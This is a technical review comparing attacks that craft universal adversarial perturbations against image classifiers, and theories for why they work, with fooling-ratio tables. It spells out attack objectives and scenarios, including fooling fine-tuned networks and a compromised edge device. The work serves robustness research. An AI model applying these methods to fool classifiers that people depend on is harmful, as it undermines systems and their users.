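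One test of whether the shared directions matter used a random vector of Euclidean length 2,000 from the space spanned by the 100 strongest ones. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of images that had not been used to find the directions, compared with 10% for a random vector not restricted to that space and 85% for an optimized perturbation. If the decision boundaries near different images were unrelated, even the best universal perturbation would need a length of about 20,000, as random noise does.

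In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) formalized the observation in two theorems. The flat-boundary case assumes that every image lies at distance 1 from its nearest boundary and that the normals to these boundaries lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional pixel space. A random vector from this subspace typically has about $1/\sqrt m$ of its length along any one normal, so a length of order $\sqrt m$ is enough to reach most boundaries. Random noise needs a length of order $\sqrt d$. As in the theorem of Frei and colleagues, the perturbation is universal only up to sign.

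In deep networks, the normals typically spread over more dimensions than there are classes, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concede that the flat model doesn't fully explain the vulnerability. The extra dimensions also matter for the collapse account, because they imply that the Jacobian $J(x)$ differs between images. If it were the same at every image, as in a linear classifier, all the normals would fit into $C-1$ dimensions. This variation makes it less likely that one pattern shifts all features equally.

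Their second theorem adds curvature. A step parallel to a flat boundary never reaches it. If the boundary bends around the image, the same step does reach it, and the sharper the bend, the shorter the step. In the theorem's quadratic model with curvature $\kappa$, a sideways step of length $\sqrt{1/\kappa-1}$ is enough. For $\kappa=0.04$ this is 4.9 times the image's distance from the boundary. Suppose now that the boundaries near almost all images bend at least this much along most directions of one $m$-dimensional subspace. Random vectors from the subspace with length

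$$\kappa^{-1/2}+\kappa^{-1}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

then fool, on average, at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of the images, where $\beta$ allows for directions without the required curvature. The theorem assumes nothing about the normals, and a single fixed sign is enough because the boundary bends towards the image on both sides.

They tested this on LeNet, a small network, using CIFAR-10. They averaged the curvature matrices of the decision boundary near 100 training images and kept the directions with the largest average curvature. Random vectors from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images, though they were only one fifth as long as the noise needed to fool it on most images. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to reach a similar rate. Random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled the network clearly less often. The high-curvature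 subspaces of LeNet and a second network also overlapped, which would help explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

The quantitative test covers only this small network. For ImageNet, the evidence for shared curvature is a set of plotted cross-sections of the boundary. The theorem also does not explain why training bends the boundaries in shared directions.

Shared normals would supply part of what the collapse account lacks. Shared curvature is independent of collapse and could also explain universal perturbations, without requiring the features of different images to move together. Reversing the perturbation's sign could distinguish the collapse and curvature explanations. In the simplex calculation, the shortest shared shift fools only images of the dominant class when reversed. Extending that calculation shows that a shared shift must be at least as long as the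 distance between two class means to fool all classes but one with either sign, and that reversing such a shift changes the dominant class. If curvature is responsible, $v$ and $-v$ should fool about equally many images. The LeNet result fits curvature better, because a random draw from the subspace is as likely to produce $-v$ as $v$.

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet that linked each class to the class in which most of its fooled images ended up. The graph had separate components, most with their own dominant label. This also fits poorly with one rigid shift on a perfect simplex, which would have produced only one component. The researchers suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space.

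### Directions to which a layer is most sensitive

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, leave the decision boundary aside and look for the pattern that disturbs a chosen layer most. With $J_i(x)$ for the Jacobian of layer $i$ at image $x$, they maximize the approximate total change in that layer's output over a batch of images:

$$\sum_j \|J_i(x_j)\,v\|_q^q \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|v\|_p=L .$$

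If both norms are Euclidean ($p=q=2$), the solution is the top right singular vector of the matrix $A$ formed by stacking the Jacobians of all the images. This vector is the input direction that $A$ stretches most.

For a small example, take a layer with a single neuron and three images of two pixels each. Every image contributes one row:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\\0.8&-0.6\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^\top A=\begin{pmatrix}2.28&0\\0&0.72\end{pmatrix}.$$

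Brightening the first pixel raises the neuron's output at all three images, but the effect of brightening the second depends on the image. The top right singular vector is $(1,0)$, with singular value $\sqrt{2.28}\approx1.51$. The power method finds it by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by $A^\top A$ and rescaling the result to length 1. Starting from $(0.6,\,0.8)$, it produces $(0.92,\,0.39)$, $(0.99,\,0.13)$ and then $(1.00,\,0.04)$.

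For an early layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, $A$ would take up about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets never store it, because the power method needs only products with $A$ and $A^\top$, which automatic differentiation computes without it. For a budget in the maximum norm, they use a generalized power method that keeps only the sign of each entry at the end of a step, so the pattern changes pixels by the full budget.

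With 64 images and a budget of 10, Khrulkov and Oseledets's best patterns fooled VGG-16 on 52% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet-50 on 44%. With only 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. The VGG-19 pattern fooled the other two networks more often than their own patterns did, with rates of 60% on VGG-16 and 47% on ResNet-50. Many of the patterns look like the images that most excite edge-detecting neurons. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the patterns add many false edges to an image, which would disturb any network that relies on edges. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) later combined the method with a limit on how many pixels may change.

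The singular value itself is a poor predictor of how well a pattern works. On VGG-19, a layer with a singular value of 785 gave the pattern with a 60% fooling ratio, while one with 3,064 gave only 52%. Differences in scale between layers may explain some of this. Khrulkov and Oseledets state that singular values are generally larger in VGG-19 than in VGG-16, in line with the fooling ratios, but the values are larger in VGG-16 for all four layers where they list both.

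Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, apply the same algebra without looking inside the network. They run an image-specific attack on a few images, scale each resulting perturbation to length 1, stack these directions as rows and take the top right singular vector. Their theorem depends on $\lambda$, the average squared cosine between this vector and the image-specific directions. If the longest image-specific perturbation has length $\varepsilon$, then a step of $\varepsilon/\delta$ along the shared vector, for any positive $\delta$ below $\sqrt\lambda$, fools at most

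$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\delta^2}$$

fewer of the images than the original attack does, as a share of all images. The theorem assumes that any change with a large enough component along an image's own attack direction also fools the network on that image. If the rows of $A$ above were attack directions, $\lambda$ would be $2.28/3=0.76$. With $\delta=0.5$, a step twice as long as the longest image-specific perturbation would lose at most 32 percentage points.

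The guarantee again holds only up to sign, because the theorem allows a separate choice of sign for each image. It therefore establishes a shared line but not a single shared perturbation. For example, changing the third row from $(1,0)$ to $(-1,0)$ leaves $A^\top A$ unchanged, but a step along $(1,0)$ now moves two images towards their boundaries and the third away from its own.

In experiments on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, using 128 or 1,024 images worked no better than using 64. The fooling ratios were only 9–13% for perturbations with 4% of the average image's length, and 24–38% at 14.2%. The 2016 algorithm did about as well when Kamath and colleagues restricted it to the same 64 images, but it had done far better with 10,000 images at a relative length of 4%. The strongest shared direction is therefore easy to find, but it explains only a small part of what universal perturbations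 can do.

The Jacobian-based account comes closest of the rival accounts to supplying the missing step, since it involves finding a pattern $v$ that makes $J(x)v$ long for many images at once. But its objective does not constrain the direction of $J(x)v$, so two images whose features move in opposite directions contribute as much as two whose features move together, whereas the simplex calculation needs a common direction. To test whether the features move in a common direction, one could add a universal perturbation to many images and record how far and in which direction each last-layer feature moves. Parallel movements longer than $R$, the length of a centred class mean, would support the repaired collapse argument, while long movements in scattered directions would point to sensitivity alone.

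### The perturbation as a feature of its own

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) propose that a network treats a universal perturbation as a strong feature and the image underneath as noise. To test this, they compute the network's logits for the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two. They consider the image or the perturbation dominant if its logits correlate more strongly with those of the sum than the other's do.

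They first tried the measure on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, adding the two images in each pair. In 445 pairs, VGG-19 assigned the sum to the same class as one of the two photographs, and the correlation identified the right photograph in 96% of these cases. They then used a universal perturbation optimized to make VGG-19 predict "sea lion". The logits of the perturbed image correlated strongly with those of the perturbation and hardly at all with those of the clean image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, left the image's correlation at 0.91. With image-specific perturbations, the image remained dominant even though the prediction changed.

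If images are only background, an attacker should be able to compute a universal perturbation from almost any photographs. Zhang and colleagues computed patterns for eight target classes on ImageNet and on three other collections, two of everyday objects and one of scenes. On GoogLeNet, the patterns from ImageNet changed 77.7% of predictions on average, and those from the other collections changed 76.4–76.8%. The ImageNet patterns sent 59.9% of images to the target class, and the others sent 58.9–60.0%. Ye and colleagues argue in part that a perturbation generalizes because it works on some images of a class and the others resemble them. These results weaken that part of their argument, because patterns computed on scene photographs worked on ImageNet's classes without being fitted to examples of them.

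The comparison of images to noise has limits. Photographs worked better as background than white images or Gaussian noise, so they contribute something that plain noise lacks. The main correlation plots use one image and one network, and in them a perturbation without a target class dominates less. The supposed feature also mostly fails to carry over to other networks. The sea lion pattern computed on AlexNet changed 47–60% of predictions on four other networks, but sent at most 0.13% of images to "sea lion". The target class carried over to a sizeable share of images only between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19.

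Jetley, Lord and Torr argue, according to Zhang and colleagues, that universal perturbations behave like features by exploiting directions of high curvature. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) connects their work with the conclusion that networks' high accuracy and their vulnerability are related.

A strong feature that pulls most images into one class would produce label dominance, as a shared shift does. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) note that earlier reports of label dominance lacked a justified explanation, and offer their own. The feature explanation is compatible with collapse but does not need tight clusters. The two explanations differ in what should remain of the image's own signal after the perturbation is added.

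On a perfect simplex with 1,000 classes, a shared shift just long enough to fool the network adds a second peak to the logits, as high as the image's. If the perturbation alone produces the logits of the shift, the image's logits and the perturbation's logits each correlate with their sum at about 0.71. Lowering the image's correlation to 0.1 would take a shift ten times as long. A correlation near zero therefore means that the perturbation either suppresses the image's features or far overshoots the boundary. Some overshoot is likely, because Zhang and colleagues' loss can keep raising the target's score after the prediction has changed. Comparing the shift's length with $R$ would distinguish the two explanations.

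### Amplification by the linear layers

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, compute a universal perturbation from a network's weights, without any photographs. Their attack, IntriUAP, treats a network as a chain of linear layers, such as convolutions, with simple nonlinear operations in between. ReLU activations and max pooling never increase the distance between two inputs. Any amplification must therefore come from the linear layers, and the whole network can stretch a perturbation by at most the product of their largest singular values:

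$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\prod_k\|W_k\| .$$

This also suggests why different images should share sensitive directions. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the Jacobian is

$$J(x)=W_\ell\,D_{\ell-1}(x)\,W_{\ell-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1 ,$$

where each $D_k(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Only these switches depend on the image. The weights are the same for all images, so a direction that the early layers amplify strongly is likely to matter for many of them. The account can thus serve as a cause of the shared normals and singular vectors.

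To find such a direction, Yan and Tian compute for each layer the input direction $v_k$ that it stretches most. They then adjust the perturbation $\xi$ so that the change $\delta_k(\xi)$ arriving at each layer lines up with $v_k$:

$$\max_{\xi}\ \sum_k \big|\langle \delta_k(\xi),v_k\rangle\big|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\xi\|_\infty\le 10 .$$

They start from an artificial input instead of a photograph, such as random noise or ImageNet's average colour with some variation. The table gives the percentage fooling ratios they report on ImageNet's validation images, including those for versions of the attack that use only the first half or quarter of the network. The last column gives their figures for the 2021 attack of Zhang and colleagues, which also uses no photographs.

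| Network | IntriUAP, whole network | First half | First quarter | 2021 attack of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.0 | 90.0 | 81.4 | 91.1 |
| VGG-16 | 93.4 | 67.1 | 58.0 | 89.5 |
| VGG-19 | 92.3 | 78.6 | 73.5 | 86.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 60.4 | 56.2 | 40.7 | 87.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 65.5 | not reported | not reported | 65.4 |

IntriUAP works best on AlexNet and the VGG networks, which are plain chains of layers. GoogLeNet joins parallel branches and ResNet-152 adds the input of each block to its output, so Yan and Tian's formula, which assumes a chain, describes them less well. Their abstract reports that the attack's performance drops by 4% when it has access to only half of the linear layers. The results for AlexNet and GoogLeNet match that figure, but the drop on VGG-16 is 26 percentage points.

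A larger gap in the theory is that an upper limit on amplification does not show that any perturbation comes near it. For example, if two layers have weights $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$, the product of their largest singular values is 100, but together they stretch every input by exactly 10, because each amplifies the direction that the other leaves unchanged. Yan and Tian's derivation also ignores what the switches remove as the perturbation passes from one linear layer to the next. The switches seem to matter in practice, since the fooling ratio on GoogLeNet dropped from 60% to 48% when Yan and Tian replaced the average-colour input with Gaussian noise.

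The attack does not use classes or class means, so amplification is an explanation that does not depend on collapse. On AlexNet, a pattern constructed using only the first quarter of the network had a fooling ratio of 81%. But the remaining layers still determine whether the disturbance changes the prediction, and collapse in those layers could make a change more or less likely. To separate the two effects, one could freeze the early layers, train the later ones to different degrees of collapse and add the same early-layer pattern each time. If amplification alone is responsible, the fooling ratio should stay about the same as the spread within classes shrinks. A rising ratio would mean collapse adds to the vulnerability.

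## Attack experiments on the last layer and on other layers

The second statement behind FG-UAP is that the layer in which collapse occurs is the best one to attack. If this is true, a perturbation computed on the last-layer features should have a higher fooling ratio than one computed on any other layer of the same network. Ye and colleagues compared their attack mainly with attacks on the logits. Other researchers have attacked much earlier layers, mostly to obtain perturbations that work on networks they can't inspect.

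### The objective of FG-UAP

The name stands for "feature-gathering universal adversarial perturbation". The attack passes each image through the network twice, once clean and once with the current perturbation $\delta$ added, and computes the cosine similarity of the two last-layer features:

$$\mathcal L(\delta)=\frac{\langle h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\rangle}{\|h(x)\|\;\|h(x+\delta)\|}.$$

The attack then adjusts $\delta$ to lower the average of this quantity over a batch of 32 images, clips every pixel change to at most 10/255, and moves to the next batch. For convolutional networks, it makes ten passes through the images. It uses no labels, so the attacker needs only the network's weights and some photographs.

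For example, a clean image might have a last-layer feature with two entries, $h=(3,4)$. If the perturbation changes this to $(4,3)$, the cosine between the clean and perturbed features is $(12+12)/(5\cdot5)=0.96$. If it changes $h$ to $(5,0)$, the cosine is $15/25=0.6$. Doubling the feature to $(6,8)$ moves it farther than either change but leaves the cosine at 1, because the cosine depends only on direction.

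In the convolutional networks that Ye and colleagues attacked, the last-layer features come out of a ReLU and have no negative entries, so the cosine can't fall below zero. In the example it can't fall below 0.6, because no vector without negative entries points further from $(3,4)$ than $(5,0)$ does. To bring the cosine close to zero, a perturbation has to suppress the neurons that the clean image activates and activate others. One pattern could do this for many images at once by strongly activating a few neurons that most images barely activate, which would move the images' features in a common direction.

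The loss contains no term for the prediction, so a low loss does not guarantee a high fooling ratio. If the final layer in the example has the weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the logits equal the features, and the small turn from $(3,4)$ to $(4,3)$ changes the predicted class at a cosine of 0.96. If the feature also has a third entry that the final layer ignores, moving the feature from $(3,4,0)$ to $(3,4,12)$ lowers the cosine to $25/(5\cdot13)=0.38$ but leaves the prediction unchanged. ResNet-50 allows many such movements, because at least 1,048 of the 2,048 dimensions of its last-layer feature have no effect on the logits.

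The loss also keeps falling after the prediction has changed. On a perfect simplex of 1,000 classes centred at zero, a shared shift towards one class mean reaches the decision boundary when the cosine has dropped to 0.71, and a longer shift brings the cosine closer to zero. This overshoot helps with images that lie on the far side of their class mean and need a longer shift.

Oddly, the published algorithm starts from $\delta=0$, where the two features coincide, so their cosine is at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is exactly zero. Rounding errors presumably move $\delta$ away from zero, because the optimizer, Adam, scales up even tiny gradients to steps of nearly normal size.

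### Fooling ratios on known networks

Ye and colleagues attacked six convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and three DeiT vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them by attention instead of convolution. Their closest control is Cosine-UAP, a 2021 attack by Zhang and colleagues that also lowers a cosine similarity but computes it on the logits. The table gives percentage fooling ratios at a budget of 10/255. Its last column shows the best of the five other attacks in the comparison.

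| Network | FG-UAP (features) | Cosine-UAP (logits) | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.77 | 96.5 | 96.44 |
| GoogLeNet | 91.53 | 90.5 | 90.37 |
| VGG-16 | 98.45 | 97.4 | 94.30 |
| VGG-19 | 97.77 | 96.4 | 94.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.43 | 95.44 | 94.96 |
| ResNet-152 | 95.59 | 90.2 | 92.7 |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.54 | 90.75 | not reported |
| DeiT-S | 83.47 | 81.13 | not reported |
| DeiT-B | 85.58 | 69.25 | not reported |

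FG-UAP performs best on every network. On the convolutional networks, it leads the strongest rival by 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points. Ye and colleagues report no repeated runs, but they give two figures for FG-UAP on ResNet-50, 96.23% and 96.43%. These differ by only 0.2 points, so a one-point lead, though small, is probably not due to chance.

The larger gaps are less certain. On ResNet-152, FG-UAP leads Cosine-UAP by 5.4 points in the main comparison, but in a smaller test it led by 0.5 points with 64 images per attack and by 1.4 with 32. The 90.2% for Cosine-UAP in the main comparison seems to come from an earlier publication. Ye and colleagues certainly took some baselines from other papers, since their row for the 2016 algorithm repeats the figures that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published. The AlexNet column in that row gives the result for CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet.

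FG-UAP leads Cosine-UAP by 16 points on DeiT-B, compared with about two on the smaller transformers. From DeiT-S to DeiT-B, Cosine-UAP loses 12 points while FG-UAP gains two. Cosine-UAP's drop could reflect a real weakness of attacks on logits, or the attack may have been run with unsuitable settings. Ye and colleagues halved the step size and doubled the number of passes when they ran their own attack, FG-UAP, on the transformers.

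FG-UAP appears to have a further advantage over the 2016 algorithm, because Ye and colleagues apparently used the same 50,000 validation images to compute the perturbation and to score it. But the effect of this overlap must be small. When they computed the perturbation from only 1,000 of the images, the fooling ratio on all 50,000 fell by less than one point on each convolutional network, even though at least 98% of the scored images were then new to the attack. On ResNet-152 the ratio was 94.83%. Even if the perturbation fooled the network on all 1,000 images used to compute it, the ratio on the other 49,000 would still be 94.7%.

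### Why features might beat logits

Ye and colleagues take the high fooling ratios as confirmation that layers with variability collapse are the right ones to attack. The comparison with Cosine-UAP can't support that conclusion, because their reasoning about collapse implies that the logits should be the better target, but attacking the logits worked less well.

They also chose the features because a more expressive space gives the attacker more directions. This might apply to VGG-16, whose last-layer feature has 4,096 entries against 1,000 logits, but it doesn't apply to the transformers. The last-layer features of DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and DeiT-B have 192, 384 and 768 entries, fewer than the number of logits, so every change in the features shows up in the logits unless the weight matrix is degenerate. An attack on the logits can then use every direction available to an attack on the features.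 Yet the largest lead in the table is on DeiT-B, while VGG-16, with its 3,096 additional dimensions, has a lead of one point.

On every network, the two attacks do differ in how the cosine weighs a given change. The final layer stretches some feature directions, shrinks others, and adds the constants $b_c$, so the same change in the features can lower one cosine a lot and the other only a little. The two objectives therefore have different gradients, and one may be easier to optimize. This explanation doesn't require collapse or extra freedom.

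Ye and colleagues downloaded trained networks and attacked each at its last layer. They didn't vary collapse, either by training a network to different degrees of it or by applying their cosine loss to earlier layers, where collapse is weaker. Their results show that a perturbation computed on the last-layer features fools known networks slightly more often than one computed on the logits, but not whether features from a layer halfway through the network would have worked as well.

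### One image per class, or fewer

Ye and colleagues treat the test with 1,000 images, one for each ImageNet class, as separate evidence that one image can represent the rest of its class. The fooling ratio fell by between 0.41 points (on ResNet-50) and 0.76 points (on ResNet-152), which they take to confirm variability collapse.

Their own tests with still fewer images weaken this reading. With 32 photographs, randomly rotated and mirrored, FG-UAP still reached 97.20% on VGG-16 and 88.63% on ResNet-152. The photographs covered at most 32 classes, so at least 968 classes had no image in the set. The perturbation's success on those classes can't be explained by its having already worked on a similar image of the same class. Cosine-UAP did nearly as well with 32 photographs, reaching 96.46% and 87.20%.

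In the supplement to their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues used a related method, Simple-UAP, to compute perturbations from images of a single class. These performed almost as well as perturbations computed from all classes. Together with the 2020 finding that photographs of scenes work nearly as well as ImageNet's own images, this suggests that whatever makes universal perturbations generalize is common to images of all classes, so redundancy within a class can't be the main reason.

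The single-class result is easier to reconcile with the repaired version of the collapse argument, in which the perturbation shifts the features of all images by the same vector. Images of any one class would then be enough to find out how a pattern shifts images of the other classes. The result fits equally well with the idea that the perturbation acts as a strong feature and the photograph as background. The test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because neither depends on how tightly the images of one class cluster.

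### Steering images into a chosen class

To make a network give a particular wrong answer, Ye and colleagues combine the cosine loss with the target class's logit. (Their formula adds the logit to a loss that the attack minimizes, which would push images away from the target, so the plus sign is presumably a misprint.) They compare this attack with Zhang and colleagues' 2020 attack, using VGG-16 and ten target classes.

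FG-UAP sent between 72.7% and 83.7% of images to the target, with an average of 79.1%. The older attack averaged 68.9%, but most of the difference comes from two classes on which it reached only 48.0% and 24.3%. On the other eight, the two attacks were usually within a few points of each other, and the older attack was slightly ahead on one class.

Both attacks did best on an eleventh class, brain coral, with 93.7% for FG-UAP and 91.4% for the other attack. Untargeted FG-UAP also sends most images to this class on VGG-16. A perfect simplex can't explain this preference, because it would make all target classes equally hard to reach. The targeted attack doesn't isolate the effect of attacking features, because its second term acts on a logit.

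### Transfer from the last layer

Ye and colleagues tested every FG-UAP perturbation on all nine networks to measure transfer. Fooling ratios between different convolutional networks ranged from 39.5% (from AlexNet to ResNet-152) to 95.5% (from VGG-19 to its close relative VGG-16). Perturbations computed on ResNet-152 fooled the other convolutional networks on 51–86% of images.

Vision transformers were much harder to fool with perturbations computed on other networks. The most effective of these changed 36.79% of a transformer's predictions, and it was computed on another transformer, DeiT-B. Perturbations computed on convolutional networks changed 13–32% of transformers' predictions, while those computed on transformers fooled convolutional networks on 22–57% of images. The perturbation computed on DeiT-B fooled that network on 85.58% of images, but those computed on other networks fooled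 it on at most 21.41%.

Neural collapse doesn't constrain how features respond to pixels, so by itself it gives no reason to expect perturbations to transfer between networks. Where they do transfer, the two networks' feature extractors must respond to them in similar ways. The gap in transfer between convolutional networks and transformers is consistent with this.

FG-UAP's transfer results remain comparable to those of more recent attacks. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports that perturbations its new attack computed on AlexNet fooled that network on 97.2% of images, and GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 on 54.0%, 68.2%, 63.0% and 38.9% respectively. Ye and colleagues' 2022 figures for FG-UAP are 0.6 to 1.8 points higher on all five networks. Differences of this size between separate papers don't establish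 a ranking, especially since the overlapping images gave FG-UAP an advantage. When only 500 images were available, the new attack clearly outperformed the others tested in its paper, averaging 60.0% across the five networks against 52.5% for the runner-up.

### Attacks that stop at the earlier layers

The idea of attacking an inner layer to make perturbations transfer better predates FG-UAP. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, published in 2019, starts from a finished image-specific perturbation and increases its effect on one chosen inner layer of the known network. This makes the perturbation more successful on other networks.

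For universal perturbations, Liu, Feng and colleagues, in *TRM-UAP* (2023), argue that the early layers are the better target. Early convolutional layers respond to generic patterns such as edges, which different networks are likely to share, while later layers respond to patterns specific to one network. TRM-UAP needs no photographs. It feeds the network artificial images made of noise and jigsaw patterns, simple ones first and more complex ones later, and looks for a perturbation $v$ that maximizes

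$$\sum_{i=1}^{l'}\log\|C_i^{+}\|-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{l''}\log\|C_i^{-}\| .$$

Here $C_i^{+}$ contains the positive outputs of convolutional layer $i$ and $C_i^{-}$ the negative ones, both for the artificial image with $v$ added, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two sums. Because a ReLU blocks negative values, a perturbation that raises the first sum and lowers the second greatly increases activity in the following layers. The objective includes layers only up to $l'$ and $l''$.

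Liu and colleagues chose these depths separately for each network, so "shallow" can mean less than a third of the convolutional layers or all of them. On VGG-19 they kept the first 80% of the convolutional layers. On ResNet-152 they kept the first 30% for the positive outputs and the first 20% for the negative ones. On AlexNet they kept all five layers for the positive outputs and only the first for the negative ones.

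At a budget of 10/255, TRM-UAP fooled the five networks used to craft its perturbations on 86.4% of images on average, while Cosine-UAP reached 84.1% when it was also trained without real images. TRM-UAP did better on four of the networks and worse on GoogLeNet. An attack that ignores the last-layer features and the logits can therefore match one that uses the logits, at least when neither has real images.

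The argument that stopping early improves transfer is stronger than the evidence for it. Liu and colleagues varied the depth in steps of 10% and found that using only some of the layers gave the best results, most clearly on the deeper networks. But they tested each perturbation only on the network it came from, and their reasoning about shared generic features doesn't obviously explain why stopping early would help there. IntriUAP, by contrast, lost 26 points on VGG-16 when Yan and Tian restricted it to the first half of the network. Whether the later layers add anything seems to depend on the objective as much as on the network.

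Published results for perturbations computed on ResNet-50 allow a rough comparison of attacks at different layer depths on unknown networks. The last row shows PSP-UAP, from *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025). PSP-UAP also tunes the share of convolutional layers in its loss and adds reweighted samples and transformations such as rotation and shuffling. All figures are fooling ratios in percent.

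| Attack on ResNet-50 | Layers in the objective | Real photographs | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG-UAP | last-layer feature | 50,000 | 52.6 | 79.2 | 75.8 | 65.2 | 59.7 | 66.5 |
| TRM-UAP | convolutions up to a tuned depth | none | 46.5 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| PSP-UAP | convolutions up to a tuned depth | none | 51.8 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 60.9 | 62.2 | 67.8 |

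The last-layer attack transfers better than TRM-UAP to all five networks and about as well as PSP-UAP. This could be partly because it uses real photographs. TRM-UAP and PSP-UAP both stop at a tuned depth but differ by seven points, which shows how much other parts of an attack also matter.

On the five networks that FG-UAP and TRM-UAP both cover, FG-UAP averages 96.2% and TRM-UAP 86.4% when each perturbation is tested on the network it was made from. Over the twenty pairings of a source network with a different victim, the averages are 62.6% and 60.0%. The lead of FG-UAP, the last-layer attack, therefore shrinks from about ten points to under three when the victim is unknown. This is consistent with the view that late features are more specific to a network, but it does not support the stronger claim that an attacker who wants transfer should avoid them.

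### When the victim fine-tunes the network

The case for low layers is better when the victim is a modified copy of the known network. Many developers download a pre-trained network and fine-tune it, that is, continue its training on their own task. Ban and Dong, in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), consider an attacker who has the public version but knows neither the new task nor the new weights. They found that fine-tuning changes the weights of the early layers least. Their attack, L4A, therefore looks for a universal perturbation that makes the output of the first layer as large as possible,

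$$\max_\delta\ \mathbb E_x\,\|f_1(x+\delta)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le0.05 ,$$

where $f_1$ is the output of that layer and the images $x$ come from ImageNet. The budget is equivalent to about 13/255, somewhat larger than in the other experiments. Ban and Dong measured the error rate after the attack, which includes the mistakes that a network makes on clean images, so their percentages aren't fooling ratios.

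On a ResNet-101, the basic version of L4A produced an error rate of 37% on ImageNet, while UAP-EPGD, an attack that uses the network's class predictions, reached 95%. After the network was fine-tuned on ten other tasks, L4A was the stronger attack, with an average error rate of 67% compared with 59% for UAP-EPGD. L4A also had the higher average on a ResNet-50 (71% to 69%) and a vision transformer (94% to 67%). Adding a second layer or random noise to the objective raised L4A's average on the two ResNets to 72% and 78%.

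An attack can therefore be weaker than another on the original network but stronger on networks fine-tuned from it. This result has limited bearing on neural collapse because Ban and Dong used networks pre-trained without class labels, so there were no classes to collapse during that training. They had to train a linear classifier on top before they could run UAP-EPGD.

To explain the reversal, Ban and Dong measured how closely the gradients for consecutive images agree during an attack. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 for L4A and less than 0.002 for UAP-EPGD. If every image gives nearly the same gradient, the perturbation should depend little on which images the attacker used, and so should still work on a different task. They also report that, across eight attacks, higher agreement goes with higher success after fine-tuning, but this relation depends entirely on L4A. Among the other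 seven attacks, it is slightly negative because UAP-EPGD has the lowest agreement and the highest success.

One of Ban and Dong's observations is relevant to the third statement behind FG-UAP, that more collapse brings more vulnerability. After five epochs of fine-tuning on the STL10 dataset, a network classified 95.4% of clean images and 55.0% of perturbed images correctly. By epoch 19, its accuracy had risen by 1.6 points on clean images but dropped to 29.0% on perturbed ones. Longer training made the network more vulnerable, which is consistent with the statement, but they didn't measure collapse, so their experiment doesn't show that collapse was the cause.

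### The same objective at different depths

FG-UAP differs from both TRM-UAP and L4A in the layer it attacks, the loss and the images, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the layer. Ban and Dong also varied the layer alone, dividing each network into five blocks and attacking one block at a time with L4A. The lowest block was the best target after fine-tuning, but on ImageNet itself, attacking the middle blocks produced the highest error rates.

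Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues (2024) make a second such comparison in *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning*, using networks trained on ImageNet. They study systems in which a small device computes the first layers of a network and sends the result to a server that computes the rest. An attacker who gains control of the device can read the first layers but doesn't know the later layers or the predictions.

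The attacker picks a target class and collects 50 images of it and 1,000 images of other classes. The attacker then trains a small auxiliary classifier at one or more of the accessible layers to distinguish the two groups by their intermediate features. Using another 1,000 images, the attacker computes a universal perturbation, adjusting it until the auxiliary classifiers classify perturbed images as the target class. Rossolini and colleagues scored the perturbations on 5,000 separate images, which avoids the overlap in the FG-UAP experiments.

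The table gives the percentage of images that the complete network still classified correctly when the target was the tench (a fish) and the budget was 10/255. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The columns show how much of the backbone (the part of the network before the final classifier) the attacker could read.

| Network and layers attacked | First quarter | First half | First three quarters | Whole backbone |
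|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, deepest accessible layer only | 33.1 | 23.4 | 34.4 | 26.7 |
| ResNet-50, several accessible layers | 33.1 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 22.4 |
| MobileNetV2, deepest accessible layer only | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.2 | 19.6 |
| MobileNetV2, several accessible layers | 12.3 | 15.3 | 14.3 | 10.3 |

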